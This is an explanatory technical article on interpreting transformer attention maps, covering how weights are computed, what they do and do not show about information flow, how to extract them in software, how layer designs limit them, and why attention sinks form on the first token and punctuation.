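# Reading transformer attention maps layer by layer: token dependencies, context range and the limits of the reading

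## What an attention map records

An attention map is a table of numbers from inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. For one small component of the network and one piece of text, it shows how strongly each position in the text draws on the others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They printed a few example maps in the appendix and remarked that many of these components seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentence. People have plotted such maps ever since, mostly to see which words the model connects and whether it uses text from far back or only the last few lines. The maps answer these questions less fully than they first appear to, because of how the numbers are calculated.

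### Tokens, layers and heads

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors and adds its output to them, so each position holds a running total of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier layers wrote.

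In each layer, only attention moves information between positions; the rest of the layer works on each position separately. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and each head in each layer has its own map. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for a single sentence. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text that has 36 layers of 32 heads and so produces 1,152 maps.

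At every position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream. The query encodes what information would be useful at that position. The key encodes what information the position offers, in a form that queries can match. The value holds the content that the head copies when there is a match. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a scared, winged creature. If a head specialises in fetching adjectives, the query at "creature" matches the keys at "scared" and "winged", and the head adds the values from those two positions to the residual stream at "creature". Later layers can then use this information to predict "fly" or "dart" as the next word rather than "stroll".

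### One row by hand

Vaswani and colleagues put the whole operation into one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all positions, stacked so that each position has one row. QKᵀ is a square table of raw scores, containing the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results, and it is large when the vectors point the same way. Dot products tend to grow with d, the number of entries in a query vector, and dividing by √d cancels that growth. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so its standard deviation is √d. Softmax then turns each row of scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. Multiplying by V mixes the value vectors in those proportions.

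Take the text "Dogs often bark" and a head with d = 64, the size in the original transformer. The numbers here are invented. Say the query at "bark" has dot products of 16, 0 and 8 with the keys at "Dogs", "often" and "bark" itself. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. Raising e to those powers gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, and the shares are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Those three numbers are one row of the attention map. The head's mix at "bark" is then 0.67 times the value vector from "Dogs", plus 0.09 times the one from "often", plus 0.24 times its own. (Without the division, "Dogs" would have taken 0.9997 of the row. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that rows this lopsided leave the training procedure almost no gradient to learn from.)

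The dot product by itself ignores word order, so the model has to add position another way. The common method today is rotary encoding, from *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021). It rotates each query and key by angles proportional to their positions, so the score depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) describes content as setting the size of each component of the score and distance as setting how far it has turned, so the same query can score one key higher at short range and another higher at long range.

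### Reading the heatmap

Here is the full map for the invented example, with "often" given scores of 1 and 0:

| Query position ↓ / key position → | Dogs | often | bark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dogs** | 1.00 | | |
| **often** | 0.73 | 0.27 | |
| **bark** | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

A heatmap is this table with colours in place of the numbers. The row for "bark" shows which positions "bark" draws on, and the column for "Dogs" shows which positions draw on "Dogs". Rows and columns are easy to confuse on an unlabelled plot, but their sums can tell them apart. Each query's row adds up to one, while a column need not (the "Dogs" column adds up to 2.40).

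The upper triangle is empty because the designers block each token from attending to later ones. A model that generates text from left to right has to predict each token from the ones before it, but in training it processes whole passages at once and could otherwise copy the next token. Vaswani and colleagues prevent this with causal masking, which sets every score for a later position to minus infinity before the softmax and so makes the weight exactly zero. The blank half of the plot therefore shows nothing that the model learned, and neither does the 1.00 in the top left corner, since the first token can attend only to itself. Models that read a text in both directions, such as BERT, have no such mask and fill the whole square.

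Masking also determines which rows are worth reading. If a question comes at the end of a long document, the document's rows cannot reflect the question, because those positions cannot attend to it. Any sign that the question led the model to attend to a particular sentence has to be in the rows of the question's tokens or the tokens after them. Most readers start with the last row, since the model predicts the next token from that position.

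Softmax forces every row to sum to one, so a weight is a relative share, not an absolute amount. Suppose a fourth token joins the row for "bark" and also scores 2. The weight on "Dogs" drops from 0.67 to 0.40, even though the match between "bark" and "Dogs" has not changed. When no token is useful to a head, its weights must still sum to one, and much of the weight tends to fall on an attention sink, usually the first token. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that 57% of GPT-2 small's attention went to the first token on average.

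An attention map shows the softmax part of the formula, before the multiplication by V, so it leaves out the value vectors. If the value vector at "Dogs" has length 0.1 and the one at "bark" has length 5, then "Dogs", with its weight of 0.67, adds a vector of length 0.067 to the mix, and "bark", with 0.24, adds one of length 1.2. The dimmer cell, "bark", contributes about eighteen times as much. Direction also matters, because two value vectors that point opposite ways cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, ranked tokens by several measures of importance and then blanked out the value vectors of the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens in four language models. Raw attention weights were the worst predictor of which removals would hurt, and measures that took the values into account did better.

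### Three claims in one bright cell

A reader who finds a bright cell in a heatmap may draw any of three conclusions from it:

1. This is where the head puts its weight: at this query position, so much of its mix comes from that key position.
2. This is the information the head moves: such-and-such a fact or feature travels from there to here.
3. This is what the output depends on: take the connection away and the model would answer differently.

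An attention map records only where the head puts its weight. To learn what information moves, one has to examine the value vectors and what the head does with them. Elhage and colleagues show that this is separable from the weights in the mathematics itself, since one matrix mixes across positions and a different one acts on the content at each position. To learn what the output depends on, one has to change something in the running model and see whether the answer changes. (Whether weights can count as an explanation of an output at all is a long-running dispute.)

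The three may not agree in practice. Suppose someone pastes a rental contract into a chat, and a sentence near the top sets the notice period at 60 days. About 2,000 tokens later, the person asks how much notice to give, and we want to know whether the model used that sentence.

If the last row is bright over the sentence in several heads, those heads drew on those positions, but the information they took from there need not be "60". Gandikota and colleagues ran an experiment that separates where heads read from what they read. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside one of the shapes, such as the star. The prompt ends in a colon, where the model has to answer. Sixteen heads at the colon fetch a pointer to the right panel, mostly from the word "star" in the question. The team ran the model on two different images with two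 different questions and copied parts of one run into the other. When they copied only the values that the sixteen heads read, the answer switched to the panel from the other run in 87.5% of cases. When they copied the queries and keys instead, the answer stayed the same in 98.4%. A head's weights are computed only from queries and keys, so swapping the values alone leaves that head's own weights unchanged, and its map can look the same even though it delivers different information.

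Attending to the right content does not always help a model. *MMLongCite* (2025), a benchmark for models that read long documents with images, compared how much of the evidence got high attention with whether the model cited it properly. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, high attention was necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer. When the model attended to the evidence but cited it badly, its score fell to 38.89.

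Even if the last row is dark over the sentence about notice, the answer may still depend on that sentence, because another position may have attended to it in an earlier layer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence in its own answers to trivia questions. The model produces the rating at a colon at the end of the prompt. When they cut the colon's attention to the question and the answer, the rating changed in about 10% of trials, no more often than when they cut its attention to an irrelevant position. But when they cut its attention to the line break right after the answer, the rating changed in up to 21%. Cutting the line break's own attention to the answer had a similar effect several layers earlier. So the information goes from the answer to the line break and from there to the colon, a route that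 the colon's attention to the words of the answer doesn't show.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, information from the prompt can take a longer, indirect route to the answer. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) gave models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. When models answered immediately, their answers depended heavily on the last few letters. After written reasoning, letters from all over the series counted almost equally. In both cases, however, attention from the final position to the original letters stayed on the two ends of the series. In the reasoning texts that Xue and colleagues inspected, the model had gone back over the letters and written down counts, and the final position drew partly on those counts. Similarly, a model that first copies "the contract says 60 days" into its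 reasoning could answer with very little attention to the contract in the last row of the map.

A connection can carry the information an answer uses without being necessary for that answer. In the panel task, Gandikota and colleagues let the sixteen heads pick up the other run's values only at the word "star". The answer switched in 47.3% of cases, so the link from "star" to the colon does carry the pointer. When they then blocked the colon from attending to "star", the model kept its correct answer in 99.7% of cases, because the tokens in between had also attended to "star" and passed the pointer on. Blocking only those tokens from "star" left 90.6% of answers intact, while blocking both routes left 25.3%. For the contract, this means that a bright cell, even one that demonstrably carries "60", does not show what would happen without it.

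Over many trials, the weights can still be a good predictor. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) measured how much retrieval suffers as the context fills up, across 126,473 trials on several small language models. The attention that the evidence received accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, depending on the model, while context length accounted for 2% to 8%. Most of that predictive power came from contexts where other passages competed with the evidence. Where nothing conflicted with it, attention explained only 2% to 10%, and losses were small anyway. A weak last row over the "60 days" sentence is therefore a fair reason to worry about the answer if the contract also contains an older clause with a 30-day notice period, but it means much less if there is no such clause.

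## Obtaining the maps and knowing what each layer can show

Most software that runs language models never stores a full attention map, because the map is large and the model uses only the resulting mix of value vectors. FlashAttention, a common fast method, processes each row one block of keys at a time. As *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) explains, the method keeps the largest score so far and a running sum of exponentials, and updates the output with each block.

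The invented row for "bark", with scores of 2, 0 and 1, shows how this works. After the software processes "Dogs" and "often", the largest score is 2 and the sum of exponentials, measured relative to that score, is 1 + e⁻² = 1.14. Then "bark" adds e⁻¹ = 0.37, bringing the sum to 1.50. Dividing the accumulated output by 1.50 gives the right mix of value vectors, and the software never needs all three shares at once.

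### Switching on the slower implementation

To get the shares, one has to switch to an implementation that stores them. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running open models, its name is "eager":

```
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, attn_implementation="eager")
out = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)
one_map = out.attentions[layer][0, head]
```

Whether a model returns attention maps depends on both the attention implementation and the output settings. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* describes basic attention as building the full matrix in memory, but according to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the result omits the maps unless the user asks for them. A fast implementation may have no maps to return. The documentation of vLLM, a system for serving models, includes an attention function that returns an empty value in place of the weights.

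The mask can go wrong during extraction without any error message. In *Extracting attention maps*, the user roeehendel reported that a model built on PyTorch's fast attention function could not return maps and silently ignored the supplied mask. *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True*, a later change to the transformers library, repaired a related fault in Llama and several similar models and added tests that the fast and eager versions give matching outputs.

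Running the same comparison on one's own model is a useful check before plotting. Every weight above the diagonal should also be exactly zero, and every row should sum to one, within rounding error. If either condition fails, a homemade mask is a likely cause. Eager attention adds the mask to the scores, so a blocked position needs minus infinity. A mask of 1 for "allowed" and 0 for "blocked" blocks nothing, since adding 0 leaves a score unchanged.

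### Memory, and ways to need less of it

For one layer, *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the memory cost as the number of heads, times the square of the text's length, times the bytes per weight. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a text of 8,192 tokens and 2 bytes per weight, the whole set of maps comes to

32 × 32 × 8,192² × 2 bytes ≈ 137 GB.

That is more than fits on the 94 GB graphics card that Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, used for their measurements. Twice the length takes four times the memory, about 550 GB, and at 131,072 tokens the total is 35 TB. (Almost half of the cells are the zeros above the diagonal, but eager attention stores those too.)

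Few questions need the full maps. The last row of every map is enough to see which tokens the model attends to just before it answers, and at 8,192 tokens those rows take up 17 MB. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) used only that row to count how many keys were needed to reach 75% of the last token's attention weight in 50 texts of 4,000 tokens. Because of causal masking, earlier rows don't depend on later ones, so one can run a long document through the fast implementation, keep its keys and values, and use a slower one only for the question at the end.

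Weights can also be recovered afterwards. FlashAttention can save one number per row, the logarithm of the row's total before normalising, which for "bark" is ln 11.11 = 2.41. The weight of any cell in the row is then e raised to its recomputed score minus this number. The score of "bark" with itself was 1, so its weight is e raised to 1 − 2.41, which is 0.24, as before. *DropKV* (2026), a method for deciding which tokens a model can drop from memory, gets the weights for a window of query positions this way.

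Another option is to save only some heads' maps. At 8,192 tokens, one head's map takes 134 MB and one layer's maps take 4.3 GB. A program that saves a few maps and discards the rest before the next layer runs never has to hold more than one layer's full set at a time. Users can do this in Transformers by registering their own attention function. Hugging Face warns them to register a matching mask function too, because otherwise the library skips the mask and the custom function has to apply it.

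If the aim is a statistic per row, the maps may be unnecessary altogether. Volodichev and colleagues modified FlashAttention to gather such statistics as it runs, and sorted them by the extra work they need:

- A row's entropy (how spread out its weights are), its largest weight and the share it gives the prompt all accumulate during the normal pass.
- The weight on the previous token, on the first token or on the query's own position takes one recomputed score per row.
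- A column's total needs a second pass over all the scores. Each row's normalising total is known only once that row is finished, and it differs from row to row.
- A stored map, or a statistic that treats the map as a graph, still needs the full table.

Gathering the statistics behind five published detectors of unsupported answers, including column totals, added 16% to Qwen3-8B's running time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. In one example with 785 response tokens in a text of 7,200 tokens, storing the response rows took 2.1 GiB, while the paper's method, which does not store the maps, took 23 MiB. The method was also more accurate by three to four orders of magnitude, because the stored maps round every weight to 16 bits before the weights are summed. The paper's proof covers any sum over a row in which each weight is multiplied by a fixed function of the two positions. Attention distance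 has that form, so the method could collect it without storing a map, although the paper does not implement this.

Their program does not support sliding-window layers, which run without statistics. Many current models consist mostly of such layers.

### What the configuration rules out

In GPT-2 every layer is global: its heads can attend to everything before them. That is no longer a safe assumption, and a model's configuration file or technical report should say what kind each layer is. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* collects these details on one card per model, the newest dated 23 November 2026, and the companion page *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 138 cards by mechanism:

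| Design | What the maps can show | Cards out of 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window layers mixed with global ones | Sliding-window layers: recent tokens only | 46 |
| Linear-attention layers mixed with attention layers | Linear-attention layers: no softmax map | 23 |
| Recurrent layers such as Mamba | Recurrent layers: no softmax map | 9 |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | Only tokens that a selector let through | 14 |

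These counts are of cards, not model families, so a family with five releases can count five times. A model that combines two mechanisms appears in two rows. The gallery is one person's selection, and the counts don't measure how many people use each design.

**Sliding-window layers.** The mask removes everything beyond the window, so those weights are zero whatever the model has learned. Windows in the gallery's 2026 cards run from 128 tokens to 2,048. Google's Gemma 4 12B has 40 sliding-window layers and 8 global ones. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, has 55 and 11. In either model, five layers out of six are unable to show long-range attention. (Information can still travel further than one window by moving in steps through several layers.)

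**Linear-attention and recurrent layers** fold the earlier text into a fixed-size state instead of comparing each query with every key, so they produce no table of attention shares to plot. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 69 such layers and 24 with softmax attention. A complete set of its maps therefore covers 24 of 93 layers, and the fifth map does not come from the fifth layer. The other 69 layers also carry information forward, and a dark row in the maps does not show what came through them.

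In **sparse-attention layers**, a small learned component, called the selector or indexer, picks a limited number of earlier tokens, and the heads attend only to those. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a November successor to K3, converts K3's 24 softmax layers to this design. Its selector passes up to 2,048 tokens, or 0.2% of a full context of 1,048,576 tokens. A dark cell may mean that the head gave the token little weight or that the head never scored it. Some models also reuse a selection across layers. GLM-5.2 applies each selection to the next three layers as well, so if the same columns are bright in all four, three of those layers were restricted to the tokens selected for the first.

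Some models run the same layers several times with the same weights. Each pass starts from a different residual stream and so produces its own maps. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 distinct layers but runs the middle 12 three times, which makes 48 layer applications. With 24 heads each, that is 1,152 maps for one text, twice the 576 expected from counting distinct layers. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. On the second pass, these layers attend to the tokens selected on the first pass and to a window of 128 recent tokens, so the two maps from one layer are computed under different rules. Code that stores maps by layer number could easily overwrite the first pass with the second.

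A few other configuration entries matter less than they might seem to. In most current models, several heads share one set of keys and values, but each head has its own queries and its own map. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 8 sets of keys and values and 32 maps per layer. Position encoding can differ by layer type, as in Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, which applies rotary encoding only in its sliding-window layers. Output gates and learned sink terms change what a given weight means. Learned sinks can also limit the choice of software. Hugging Face's *gpt oss* notes that PyTorch's fast function does not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, because their sinks need the scores before the softmax.

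### When a plot of range redraws the design

Suppose a 48-layer model has Gemma 4 12B's arrangement of five sliding-window layers followed by a global one, repeated eight times. The window is 1,024 tokens, the text is 8,192 tokens, and no head has learned any preference about distance, so each spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it can attend to. A plot of average attention distance by layer, measured from the last token, would show about 512 tokens for each sliding-window layer and about 4,096 for each global one.

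The plot shows eight tall spikes with flat stretches between them. The designers assigned certain layers to distant context before training began, so the spikes are not evidence that the model learned this specialisation. Comparing only the first layer with the last is more misleading. The first is a sliding-window layer and the last is global, so range appears to grow eightfold with depth, although the average over each block of six layers stays at about 1,109 throughout.

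Real rankings of heads show traces of the same effect. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring language models' internals, ranks heads by measures such as how strongly they attend to the previous token. The top eight heads on its *gemma-3-12b* page are all in layers 5, 11, 17, 29 and 47. Gemma 3 also has five sliding-window layers for each global one, and counting from zero, all five of those layers are global. On the *llama3.3-70b-it* page, for a model with only global layers, the top heads are in layers 18, 52, 76 and 77, which don't follow this pattern. Layer type doesn't fully determine the rankings, though, since the list on the *gemma-3-27b-it* page includes a head in layer 8, which is a sliding-window layer.

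The simplest remedy is to plot the two kinds of layer separately. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models count items scattered through a long prompt, instead left Gemma's sliding-window layers out of its attention plot.

Older results need the same check before anyone applies them to new models. Vig and Belinkov found that attention distance in GPT-2 small was greatest in the deepest layers. Every layer of GPT-2 is global, so differences in window size cannot explain this. But their sentences averaged 27.7 tokens, so "distant" meant the other end of a sentence. On texts that short, a layer with a 1,024-token sliding window behaves exactly like a global one, and the spikes in the invented plot would disappear. Testing long-range attention requires texts much longer than the model's largest window.

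### Choosing the text

Much of what people know about attention heads comes from short inputs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) says that interpretability research typically uses short contexts and controlled tasks, and calls contexts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge.

Synthetic text is good for isolating one behaviour. If a string of random tokens appears twice, a head that attends from the second copy to the first cannot be relying on grammar or meaning. This shows what the head can do, but perhaps little about what it usually does. Luger, Kamath and colleagues found several such mismatches when they looked at heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 across a broad dataset (*HeadVis*, 2026).

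Earlier work on line breaking had found that one of these heads helps the model track line width by attending from one newline to the previous one. On broad text, the same head also linked the two tokens of a year (from "776" back to "1" in 1776) and the pieces of long words (from "ability" back to "interpret"), which a study of line breaks alone would have missed. The broad examples still didn't show the full rule for years. Luger and colleagues had to put one year after another into a fixed prompt to find that the head attends strongly for 1000 to 1986 and then stops.

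Another head was labelled "answer selection" because it fetched the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. It seemed to fetch, more generally, whatever earlier content the model had marked as relevant to what comes next, though Luger and colleagues are not fully convinced that this is a single behaviour.

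A third head showed a clear pattern in a controlled test, but the pattern was hard to find in ordinary text. For the test, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say that all of them are in one country, when one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. In an ordinary passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a". An earlier head had already copied Zambia-related information to the position of "a", and when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. By the middle layers, a position may hold much more information than its own token, and the token labels on a heatmap don't show this.

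The number of texts needed depends on the head. Vig and Belinkov measured how far each head's weights depart from their average over many inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. One head that attends to the previous token scored 0.004, so a single sentence shows nearly all of its attention pattern. Studying heads that respond to content takes many more texts. If a behaviour occurs in one passage out of a thousand, a sample of 50 passages will miss it about 95% of the time. It makes sense to look for candidates in broad text first, then test a guess with controlled prompts, and then return to broad text to see how much of the head's activity the guess explains.

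### Viewing tools

The older tools start from one text. BertViz, by Jesse Vig, has three views, which Vig and Belinkov applied to GPT-2. The attention-head view draws lines between tokens for the heads of one layer, with thicker lines for larger weights. The model view shows a grid of thumbnails, one per head, with a row for each layer, and is the quickest way to see that some heads attend to the current token and others to the first. The neuron view shows the entries of the query and key vectors used to compute the weights, so a user can see which entries produced a high score. According to *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, exBERT pairs an attention view with a corpus search for tokens that have similar internal vectors.

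In HeadVis, the tool Luger and colleagues built for the work on Haiku, the user first picks a head from a scatter plot whose axes are measures such as entropy or layer number. The user then reads the passages in which that head is most active, with each token coloured by the largest weight it gives to any earlier token. Another view plots the head's queries, keys and outputs in a few dimensions. The points for the line-width head fell into separate clusters for its different behaviours, while those for the answer-selection head formed one cloud. HeadVis can also break down a single weight's score into pairs of learned features, one at the query and one at the key, which is how the team found the Zambia connection.

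HeadVis first shows the passages where a head is most active, which may not be typical of what the head does. The public release, Anthropic's *headvis*, does not let users type in a new text or rank all heads by the weight they put on a chosen pair of tokens, both of which Luger and colleagues relied on. Anthropic describes the code as a reference implementation that it does not maintain. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a hosted version on Neuronpedia with more than 36,000 heads from 37 models, so readers can study many models without installing anything.

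None of these displays helps much yet with questions about distant context. A grid of thumbnails is unreadable at 8,000 tokens. Luger and colleagues list long contexts among the extensions they would like to see, and note that heads that often attend over long distances have been studied less than others. For now, studying distant context mostly depends on selected rows and running summaries.

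## Weight on the first token and on punctuation

Heatmaps from transformer language models often have a bright column at the left edge because many heads put much of their weight on the first token, whatever the text is about. The first token is the usual attention sink, a position that receives a lot of weight although the model uses little of its content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, points out that high attention alone does not make a token a sink.

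Vig and Belinkov's figure of 57% for GPT-2 small dates from 2019, but attention sinks are still large in newer models. In a standard 15-billion-parameter model that Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained for *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), the first token received 46.7% of the attention weight on average, and 83% in layer 21.

Such percentages are hard to compare because they depend on text length. With causal masking, the second token can attend to only two positions, so a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token 0.5 in that row, 0.33 in the next, and so on. Averaged over every row after the first, this even share is about 11% in a text of 28 tokens, roughly the average length of Vig and Belinkov's sentences, and 0.6% in a text of 1,024. Their 57% is therefore about five times the even share. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained a model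 with the same 12 layers of 12 heads and measured only 6.0%, but this is about nine times the even share because the texts were 1,024 tokens long.

Training matters too. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. Doubling the amount of training text raised the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 63.3%. (This counts heads, not weight, so its closeness to Qiu and colleagues' 46.7% is a coincidence.)

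### What a sink does to a measure of range

Suppose a query position gives 80% of its weight to the first token, which is 100 tokens back, 15% to the previous token and 5% to a token 40 back. In the raw map, 85% of the weight falls more than 32 tokens away, so the head seems to specialise in distant context.

If the first token's column is removed and the rest of the row is rescaled to sum to one, the previous token gets 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75 and the token 40 positions back gets 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. In this sink-removed map, 25% of the weight falls beyond 32 tokens, and the average attention distance drops from 82 tokens to 11.

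The raw average distance also changes with the query's position. If the same head gives the same three weights at a query position 1,000 tokens into the text, the average rises to about 802, although the head still fetches content from 1 and 40 tokens back.

Dangal and Shakya reported an anomaly of this kind in July 2026. Attention appeared higher at a distance of 100 tokens than at a distance of 5 because their sampling scheme had hit the first token. An isolated jump at one distance is worth checking for a sink before treating it as evidence of long-range attention.

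### How the first token becomes a sink

An attention head's weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant to it. If the head puts that weight on ordinary tokens, it adds a mix of irrelevant values to the residual stream. The weight does much less harm on a position whose key scores highly and whose value vector is close to zero.

The first token is well placed for this. Every later position can attend to it, and its own vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text, because it can attend only to itself. Sun and colleagues traced how Llama and Qwen models turn it into a sink:

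1. In the earliest layers, attention at the first position is just a fixed linear map, since there is only one token to mix. It turns the token's vector towards one particular direction.
2. In an early layer, the feed-forward block (the part that works on each position separately) greatly amplifies vectors that point in that direction. A few entries become orders of magnitude larger than normal. These are called massive activations.
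3. The large entries stay in the residual stream through the middle layers, because later layers add comparatively little to them.
4. Before each attention step, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. This leaves the few large entries at a moderate size and shrinks the others almost to zero. With four entries, for instance, (1000, 2, −1, 3) becomes roughly (2, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006).
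5. The first token therefore enters attention as nearly the same vector in every text, and its key is nearly constant. In heads with a sink, the queries lie closer to this key than to the others, so the first token gets the highest score.

Near the end of the network, another block cancels the large entries by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the second layer amplifies the entries and the 31st cancels them.

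Which token comes first hardly matters. In seven models, Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary token in first place, and at least 98% of them developed massive activations. Few did so at later positions. It is therefore risky to start a test text with the evidence one is looking for, especially in a model that doesn't add its own start token. The sink then falls on a real word, and it is hard to tell from the map whether the prediction depended on that word. Starting the text with a line of filler keeps the sink away from the evidence.

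Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that massive activations appear in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, and that sinks begin in the layer after massive activations emerge. A plot of raw attention distance by layer could therefore jump at that depth just because the sink has started.

The second part of the mechanism is the first token's near-zero value vector. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the lengths of value vectors in several models with ordinary attention and found that the first token's was close to zero. Setting that vector to exactly zero barely changed performance.

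When Xiao and colleagues, who named the attention sink, dropped the earliest tokens from a model's memory during long generation, the model's prediction error jumped by orders of magnitude. Keeping just four initial tokens prevented this. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) recounts both results.

The worked example shows why the two experiments give different results. If the first token's value vector is already close to zero, setting it to zero leaves the head's output as it was. If the token is removed instead, softmax redistributes its 0.80 weight to the other two tokens, whose weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is five times as large as before. A sink-removed map has the same weights, but it only describes which tokens the head gets content from and does not predict what the model would do without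 its sink.

### Why models form sinks

The most common explanation is that a sink lets a head do nothing (a no-op). *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites two examples from earlier work. A head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. A head in Llama 2 7B has varied attention patterns on code but puts almost all its attention on the first token when the input is a Wikipedia article.

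A training experiment by Rizwan and colleagues gives similar evidence. They trained tiny models, with about a million parameters, to look up a value in a text of 96 tokens. The first token received 31.6% of the attention weight when the models also had to predict every token along the way, but 4.9% when training scored only the final answer. An even spread would give about 4.4%, so the sink had practically disappeared in the second case. (Rizwan and colleagues compare with 1.0%, the even share in the last row only.) Accuracy was about the same, at 32.0% and 33.3%, although neither is far above the 25% that a model would get by returning any value in the text. Sinks seem to form when many positions have to produce an output and have little useful information to attend to.

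Ran-Milo proved that a softmax model must put heavy attention weight on the first token to solve one kind of task. In this task, the input starts with a fixed start token and contains one trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. It must output zero at every other position. In a model with one attention layer, as the error goes to zero, the weight on the start token approaches 1 at every position except the trigger, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

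The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the head gives an ordinary token a weight of 0.3 at some position before the trigger. The output there must be zero, so the value matrix must shrink that token's vector almost to nothing. But the head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where the token must contribute to the average. Two inputs that differ only in this token would then produce almost the same output at the trigger, although the correct averages differ.

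The proof depends on the requirement that the weights sum to one. Ran-Milo also shows that if ReLU replaces softmax, so that all the weights in a row can be zero, one layer solves the task exactly without a sink. Small trained models behaved accordingly. For deeper softmax models, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. In a trained model with 4 layers of 4 heads, one head had no sink. The more often a real model's heads behave like the one in the task, the more of its sink this explains.

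Barbero and colleagues, whose apostrophe head is one of Ran-Milo's examples, think the sink stops heads from mixing too much information between positions. This overlaps with the no-op account, since a head that does nothing also mixes nothing. Sun and colleagues have evidence that sinks mainly limit mixing from distant text. They found that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens. They then changed which positions counted in training. When positions 1 to 4,096 counted, 46.0% of heads had a sink, compared with 13.0% for positions 1,024 to 4,096 and 1.2% for positions 2,048 to 4,096. They propose that sinks help a model make local predictions with heads that can attend to the whole text. The simple no-op account doesn't obviously predict this drop, because a head at position 3,000 can also have nothing to fetch.

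In many current models, sinks form through massive activations, but they can also form another way. The two usually occur together, and some researchers have treated sinks as a by-product of massive activations. Shi and colleagues' finding that sinks start one layer after massive activations is consistent with a causal link. But Sun and colleagues could produce either one largely without the other. When they replaced the usual normalisation with a function that works on each entry separately, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, while the share of heads with a sink rose to 61.0%. When they trained only on positions 1,024 to 4,096, the largest activation grew to 38,470 and the sinks mostly disappeared.

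Sinks may also store information that the rest of the text can use. According to Wang, Fesser and colleagues distinguish sinks that broadcast information from sinks that let a head do nothing. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can't hold a summary of the text because it can't attend to the tokens after it. At most, it can supply a constant that heads add when needed. Wang found possible signs of this in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has a separate mechanism that lets heads do nothing. Six of its layers still put 9% to 17% of their weight on the first position, and the value vectors there were at least as long as usual. Weight on punctuation is harder to interpret, because a later token can hold information about the text before it.

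### When punctuation is a sink

Periods and line breaks can become sinks in much the same way as the first token. Sun and colleagues found that in early layers these tokens attend mostly to themselves, whatever comes before them. This leaves them nearly as isolated as the first token, and the same feed-forward block amplifies them. BERT, an older model, also has sinks on its special markers. According to the survey by Su and colleagues, its early heads focus on the marker that opens the text, its middle heads on the marker that separates segments, and its deep heads on periods.

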